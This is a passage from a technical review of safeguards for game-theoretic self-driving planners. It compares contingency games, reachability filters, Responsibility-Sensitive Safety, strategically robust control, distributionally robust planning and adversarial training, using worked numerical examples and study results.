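*a*² + 4[0.5(2 − *a* − 0.89)² + 0.5(2 − *a*)²],

and its best delay rises from 0.89 seconds to 1.24. If B does adjust, the gap is 2.13 seconds and A's cost is 1.62, compared with 0.99 for the Nash plan. If B holds its speed, the gap is 1.24 seconds and A's cost is 3.83 instead of 5.73. Even the driver who loses half a second reading a road sign now passes 0.74 seconds ahead of A, just over the 0.6 seconds that B needs to clear A's path. The Nash plan left 0.39.

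The planner's confidence in its model of a person falls only after that person does something unexpected. If a driver behaves as the model predicts until the last second and then brakes, confidence falls too late for the planner to act on the change.

### Plans that share a beginning

Instead of averaging over what a person might do, a planner can prepare a separate plan for each possibility and require all of them to start in the same way. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, build this into a game. The self-driving car has a list of possible intentions *θ*, each with a probability *p*(*θ*), and chooses one plan for each to minimise

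Σ *p*(*θ*) *J*(car's plan for *θ*, person's plan for *θ*).

The plans must use identical controls until the branching time, by which the model assumes the person's intention is clear. Each version of the person makes the best response to the matching plan. The solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium with one shared segment and several branches.

The branching time determines how cautious the car is. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a crosswalk at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian at the kerb may cross. If the planner assumes the pedestrian's choice will never become clear, it has to use one plan for both cases, so the car starts braking at once, at 1.7 metres per second squared. If it assumes the choice will be clear in 1 second, the car can keep its speed until then and still stop by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the choice takes 2 seconds to become clear, the car will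 have to brake at 5. With brakes that can manage 8 metres per second squared, the car must decide within 2.4 seconds.

At the other extreme, a branching time of zero removes the shared segment, so the planner has a separate plan for each intention and must pick one, usually the plan for the most likely intention. In Peters and colleagues' main example, a jaywalker is equally likely to turn left or right, so a car that plans for only one direction is on a collision course half the time.

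They estimate the branching time by assuming that the person does exactly what the last plan predicted for one intention, then counting the observations the planner would need to reach a confidence threshold. They repeat this for the other intentions and take the longest time. With two intentions, the threshold works out at about 96%. In the crosswalk example, suppose an observation arrives every half second and each is four times as likely under one intention as under the other. Starting from 50%, the planner's confidence rises to 80%, 94% and 98%, so the branching time is 1.5 seconds. If each observation is only twice as likely, the planner needs five of them, which takes 2.5 seconds, and by then the car can no longer stop.

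This estimate therefore does not guarantee safety. Zheng and colleagues describe a stricter method that calculates the last moment at which every branch is still safe, like the 2.4 seconds above. They suggest combining the two so that the planner picks the most efficient branching time within the safe window.

Peters and colleagues simulated the jaywalker and a highway overtaking manoeuvre, each from 70 starting positions and with five levels of unpredictability in the person's movements. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, each of which failed in fewer than 1% of runs. Among these safer planners, the contingency game made better progress than one that planned as if its uncertainty would last for the whole planning period. The contingency game did even better when the researchers supplied the true branching time, which a real car could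 not know, but lost much of its advantage when they fixed the branching time at one step ahead.

The simulated people always had one of the intentions on the planner's list, and no branch covers a driver who slows down to read a road sign. Longer lists take longer to plan for, because the number of scenarios is the product of the number of intentions each person might have. One neighbour with two possible intentions gives 2 scenarios, and three such neighbours give 8. Solving time typically grows with the cube of the problem's size, so four times as many scenarios take roughly 64 times as long. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) lets the plan branch several times, so the car can respond to one driver's intention before it has worked out another's. When the plan branches again can depend on which intentions have already become clear.

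Branches can also represent different equilibria. Zhang and colleagues' merging planner allows for neighbours who play a Nash strategy and for neighbours who act as leader or follower, since these roles can switch on a real road. Only the segment that all branches share has to be safe in every case. This is one of the few safeguards that directly address two drivers following different equilibria.

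### States from which nobody can force a crash

A planner can also do without a model of what people want. It considers everything the other driver could physically do and treats the encounter as a zero-sum game, in which that driver tries to cause a collision and the self-driving car tries to avoid one. The value of the game from state *x* is

*V*(*x*) = the smallest distance between the cars if both play as well as possible.

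If *V*(*x*) is above zero, no action by the other driver can force a collision. The hidden-pursuer game applies the same reasoning to road users that the sensors cannot detect.

Suppose the self-driving car follows another car, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second. The leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop in 25 metres. The self-driving car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops in 50 metres. If it starts braking at the same instant as the leader, a gap of 25 metres is just enough, whatever the leader does. With any smaller gap, the leader can cause a crash by braking as hard as possible.

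The car can use this as a filter on its ordinary planner. Zheng and colleagues describe two types. A switching filter leaves the planner in charge while the car is well inside the safe states, then hands control to a backup manoeuvre such as full braking. A gentler type looks for the controls closest to the planner's choice that satisfy

*B*(next state) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *B*(current state),

where *B* measures the safety margin and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If the gap is 10 metres larger than necessary and *γ* = 0.2, the next step may use up at most 2 metres of that margin. The car therefore slows gradually as it gets closer to the limit, instead of braking suddenly when it arrives.

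The guarantee applies only if the car starts in a safe state, the assumed limits on braking and steering hold, and the sensors report the state correctly. Exact calculation becomes impractical when the state takes about five numbers to describe, because the grid grows too fast, and two cars already need eight. Designers therefore simplify the motion or use neural networks to approximate *V*, but proving that such a network never overestimates safety is still an open problem. A filter can also hide faults in the planner. Zheng and colleagues note that a program trained with a filter may fail to learn safe behaviour because the filter keeps correcting its mistakes.

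A backup manoeuvre also needs checking. In Cruise's left-turn crash, the safety feature avoided one collision by braking, but it left the car in the path of the vehicle that then hit it.

The biggest drawback comes from guarding against everything the other driver could physically do. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver can swerve into the self-driving car's lane at the last moment. No gap protects against this, so a strict filter would never let the car use the road.

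### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gets around this by protecting the car only against behaviour that it counts as reasonable. Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*k*) − *w*²/(2*K*).

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the leader. The car behind takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it might still be accelerating at *a*. It then brakes at *k*, while the leader brakes at up to *K*. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

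Take both cars at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, own braking of 4 and leader's braking of 8. The car behind covers 10.4 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is travelling at 21.5 metres per second. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 25. So

*d* = 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres,

or a little over 2 seconds of driving. This is the calculation from the reachability example with a delay added, which accounts for the extra 18 metres.

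Much of the distance comes from assuming that the self-driving car will brake only half as hard as the leader. If it also brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the minimum drops to 14.3 metres. But braking that hard endangers the driver behind, who may be following too closely.

The rule assumes that the leader will not brake harder than *K*. A leader that hits a stationary lorry stops almost at once, which removes its 25-metre braking distance from the formula and raises the required gap from 43 metres to 68. A self-driving car following at 43 metres would hit the wreck at about 14 metres per second if it braked at 4 m/s², but it could still stop in 39 metres by braking at 8 m/s².

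RSS also requires people to keep a safe distance from the car in front and not to cut in recklessly. If everyone follows the rules and the assumed limits hold, no collisions occur. If somebody breaks a rule, the self-driving car must still try to avoid a crash, but RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame. Under another rule, a car with right of way must not insist on it when others fail to yield, so Google's car could not have relied on the bus to let it in.

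Game-theoretic planners sometimes borrow from RSS to keep their games small. Zhang and colleagues borrowed the assumption that drivers who are not negotiating with the self-driving car will avoid hitting the vehicle in front of them.

### Between equilibrium and worst case

A Nash planner assumes that other players will follow the equilibrium, while a reachability filter guards against anything they could do. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) develops a middle course for games played over time. Each player plans against an imaginary adversary that takes over the other players' actions. The adversary tries to raise the player's cost, but incurs a penalty for departing from what the others would do in the equilibrium.

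In the crossing game, the adversary replaces B's advance *b* with some other value *b*′. A chooses *a* to minimise, and the adversary chooses *b*′ to maximise,

*a*² + 4(2 − *a* − *b*′)² − *m*(*b*′ − *b*)².

The number *m* sets how expensive it is to depart from the equilibrium. Working out the adversary's best choice leaves A with its original cost function, except that the weight on the gap rises from 4 to 4*m*/(*m* − 4). If only A plans in this way, and B's driver makes the usual best response, the equilibria are:

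| *m* | A's weight on the gap | A's delay (s) | B's advance (s) | Gap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (Nash) | 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 1.92 |
| Just above 4 | Very large | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

If B holds its speed, the gap equals A's delay. Setting *m* to 8 therefore has almost the same effect as assuming a 50% chance that B reacts, but it doesn't require estimating that chance. When *m* is below 4, the adversary gains more by shrinking the gap than it loses to the penalty, and the problem has no solution.

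Velasevic and colleagues tested the approach on a simple game in which two players together steer a number from 1 to 0 in three steps. They ran 100,000 simulations with a random constant error added to the second player's actions. Robust planning lowered the first player's cost by 15% at the median and by 24% at the 95th percentile, from 43.7 to 33.0. At the 5th percentile, where the cost was already low, it raised the cost from 0.07 to 0.65.

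The trade-off is clearer in a network of five players. When everyone behaved as expected, the robust player at the centre had a cost of 4.51, compared with 2.45 for the Nash version. When two of the other players turned hostile, the robust player's cost was 9.18, compared with 19.70 for the Nash version.

The test closest to driving simulated a line of four vehicles that should stay 20 units apart. When they started 5 units apart, the robust followers widened the gaps to slightly more than 20, whereas followers playing close to the Nash equilibrium approached 20 from below. When they started at the right distance, both kinds of follower behaved identically, so robustness did not worsen performance when there was no danger.

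In some of the games, robustness even lowered the players' total cost, because each did more of the shared work in case the others did less. None of these results guarantees that collisions won't happen. The method limits how much a departure from expected behavior can raise cost, and a designer still has to choose *m*.

### Planning with an uncertain forecast

Sometimes a driver's options are known but the probability of each is not. Distributionally robust planning estimates the probabilities from data, then plans for the worst set of probabilities within a certain distance of the estimate. Suppose the estimate gives an approaching driver a 90% chance of braking. If the permitted distance is 0.05, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the planner has to allow for a chance as low as 79%.

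In *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026) use the number of recorded decisions to calculate the permitted distance. They simulated a self-driving vehicle and a human driver approaching a crossing from 15 metres away at 20 km/h. The human repeatedly chose between braking hard and driving on, with probabilities that depended on when each vehicle would arrive. A violation meant that the vehicles came within the 3-metre safety distance. The planner could accept a violation risk of up to 10%.

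| Planner | Self-driving vehicle crosses first | Violations | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, no probabilities | 1.7% | 0% | 188.6 |
| Distributionally robust, 1,000 samples | 50.0% | About 0% | 45.3 |
| Distributionally robust, 1 million samples | 50.3% | 0.1% | 30.5 |
| Distributionally robust, 1 billion samples | 55.9% | 1.2% | 24.4 |
| True probabilities known | 58.8% | 2.9% | 18.9 |

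The worst-case planner nearly always let the human go first. With only 1,000 samples, the distributionally robust planner went first in half of the runs, with almost no violations. Börve and colleagues think the worst-case planner performed so badly because it guarded against a few extremely unlikely sequences of decisions.

Further gains came slowly because halving the permitted distance in this method takes 16 times as much data. Even a billion samples did not close the gap to a planner given the true probabilities. The researchers suspect that their formulas are more cautious than necessary. The planner also had an exact model of how the human would brake or drive on, and the human never did anything else. More data about how often drivers brake would not help it handle a driver who swerves.

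### Training against hostile traffic

Self-play can produce programs that rely too much on cooperative neighbours. One remedy is to include uncooperative neighbours in training. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) start with a neural network that predicts how traffic will move, and train it to make one or two vehicles in each scene behave as attackers. To measure how much an attacker contributes, they rerun the scene with that vehicle driving normally and compare the results.

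The attackers then stop learning, and the planner trains against them. The training puts the most weight on attacks in which the planner does worse than its original version, because some scenes are so hard that no planner could do well. The training also penalises the planner for driving differently from the original in normal traffic.

The original planner was Plan-R1, and all scores are out of 100. On a set of difficult scenes from recorded traffic, the score rose from 77.5 to 80.1 when the other vehicles replayed their recordings, and by 1.3 points when they could react. On InterPlan, a benchmark of highly interactive scenes, it rose from 56.6 to 58.7, and on the rarest kinds of scene it rose from 34.9 to 40.7. PDM-Closed, an older rule-based planner, still scored higher, with 69.6 on InterPlan and 45.9 on the rarest kinds of scene.

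When Nie and colleagues tested both versions against the attackers, Plan-R1 lost 4.2 points and the retrained planner lost 3.1. The retrained planner had also become more careful in ordinary simulated traffic. Its collision score, where higher is better, rose from 89.2 to 93.4, while its progress score fell from 87.9 to 83.6. When retrained without the penalty for changing its normal driving, the planner gained slightly more on the difficult scenes but lost 2 points on a random selection of scenes.

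This kind of training adds no computation during the drive, since the car runs the finished program, but it has no formal guarantee. The attackers can only move in ways that the traffic model can generate, and a planner that has learned to handle them may still fail against behavior that did not come up in training.

### What each safeguard assumes and what it costs

The studies use different tests, so the progress lost to each safeguard cannot be compared directly. Still, the safeguards that assume the least about people generally reduce the car's progress the most.

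| Safeguard | What it assumes about people | Progress given up |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency game | They have one of a few listed intentions, which will soon be clear | Little, if the intention becomes clear on time |
| Confidence-aware prediction | They follow the model less closely when they have recently departed from it | In the crossing game, 0.36 s of extra delay at 50% confidence |
| Distributionally robust planning | They choose from known actions with uncertain probabilities | Crosses first in 50% of runs with 1,000 samples, against 59% with perfect knowledge |
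| Strategic robustness | They may depart from the equilibrium, but large departures are less of a concern | In the crossing game, 0.34 s of extra delay with *m* = 8 |
| Adversarial training | They may attack, but only in ways that resemble real traffic | About 4 points of progress in ordinary traffic |
| RSS | They stay within set limits and follow basic rules | A 43-metre gap at 20 m/s |
| Reachability filter | They obey only the laws of physics | On a two-lane road, all of it |

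Only the last two can rule out collisions, and only while their assumptions hold. The others make a bad outcome less likely or less severe. The methods also fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. A contingency game does not plan for intentions missing from its list. A filter can still stop the car if a driver with such an intention does something dangerous, but it cannot choose a good moment to merge.

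### Does worst-case safety bring back freezing?

A worst-case filter rejects more plans as unsafe, which can bring back the freezing robot problem. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection to a 2020 study that used reachability for cars weaving through traffic. Börve and colleagues' worst-case planner behaved similarly at a crossing, going first in under 2% of runs.

RSS has the problem too, in the dense traffic where game-theoretic planning should help most. With the settings used above, two cars moving at 5 metres per second have to be 6.6 metres apart. A 4-metre car needs that distance in front and behind to merge, so the gap has to be about 17 metres. In the earlier merge with a 2-metre gap, the driver behind made room by driving 1 metre per second slower for six seconds. To open a 17-metre gap, the driver would have to keep this up for 15 seconds, and most drivers would expect the car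 to have merged long before then.

RSS still lets the car signal that it needs room, because it treats two cars as dangerously close only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways. The car can therefore indicate and move towards the lane marking while keeping a safe sideways distance. A game-theoretic planner can choose these movements for their effect on the driver behind, and the filter intervenes only if the car tries to enter the lane too soon. The car would still merge less often than a human driver who accepts gaps of 2 metres in front and behind.

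Another reply is that older worst-case methods were stricter than necessary because they ignored what the car would learn later. The hidden-pursuer planner crossed junctions where a planner that avoided the whole reachable set always froze, without weakening its guarantee. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar approach for visible drivers, in which a contingency planner handles the next few seconds and every branch of its plan must end in a state from which the car can stay safe. This helps when the danger will become clear in time to react, but not when an oncoming driver may swerve at the last moment.

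Tian and colleagues instead use a safety check that limits the worst case to actions that are plausible under the game, as long as the person behaves as it predicts. As confidence in the game's predictions falls, the check considers more actions. On recorded traffic, it was less conservative than traditional safety methods. The following-distance formula gives an idea of how much this could shorten the gap between vehicles. If the game justifies assuming that the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared instead of 8, the minimum distance at 20 metres per second falls from 43 metres to 18.

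The saving depends on the game predicting that driver's behaviour correctly. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² after all, an 18-metre gap is still enough provided the self-driving car brakes equally hard, but the driver behind it then has to react in time.
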